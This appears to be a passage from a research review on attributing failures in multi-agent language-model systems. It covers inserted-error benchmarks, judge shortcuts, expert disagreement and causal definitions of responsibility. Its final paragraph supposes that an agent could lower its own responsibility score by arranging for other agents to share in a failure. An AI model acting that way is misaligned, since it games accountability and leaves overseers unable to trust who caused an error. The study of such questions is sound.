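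The inserted errors also leave traces. In 310 of 311 runs of one agent, which plays a text game, the written reasoning stopped at the faulty step. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, identified the faulty step 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 58.8 per cent for GPT-4.1. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored almost 100 per cent, but lost between 31 and 99 points when plausible reasoning was added after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

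On a second benchmark, a classifier that saw only one turn at a time scored 50.3 per cent, the same as GPT-4.1. The classifier did better on inserted errors (66 per cent to GPT-4.1's 48) but much worse on errors that agents had made by themselves (20 per cent to 55). High scores on inserted errors are therefore weak evidence that a judge can trace the cause of a natural failure. This is a reason for caution about *AgenTracer*, which used replays and inserted errors to label its training data, although it also reports that its model beat larger models on Who&When by up to 18 per cent.

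Experts may disagree about which step was to blame. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step that contributed to a failure in 289 logs, and they differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. In one example, one expert thought the agents should have started with a web search, another accepted starting with code, and the two blamed different steps. The verdict depends on what each expert thinks the agents should have done instead, as Northcott's contrastive reading of causal claims would predict. According to In and colleagues, earlier studies made language models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer.

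*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports much closer agreement. Three annotators looked for the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.91 on one set of tasks and 0.67 on another with long programming tasks. In and colleagues set their experts a different task, giving them no guidance on how to judge and letting them mark as many steps as they liked. People may agree on the critical error in a run but not on everything that contributed to the failure.

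More formal research studies multi-agent decision processes, in which each agent sees only part of the situation and acts many times, and everyone's actions together affect what happens next. Stelios Triantafyllou, Adish Singla and Goran Radanovic showed in 2022 how to write such a process as a structural causal model, and found that some well-known definitions of actual cause then give counterintuitive results. The Halpern-Pearl definition, for example, can hold a later agent's action fixed even if that agent would have seen something different and responded to it. Their own definition takes more account of how agents' actions depend on one another.

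They also argue that an agent's responsibility should reflect how many of the actual causes it took part in, and that it matters whether an agent can manipulate its own degree of responsibility. An agent that could lower its score by arranging for others to share in a failure would have a reason to do so. To apply any of this to a real team of language models, we would need to know how each agent would have responded to messages it never received, and those responses would again depend on how we share the randomness.
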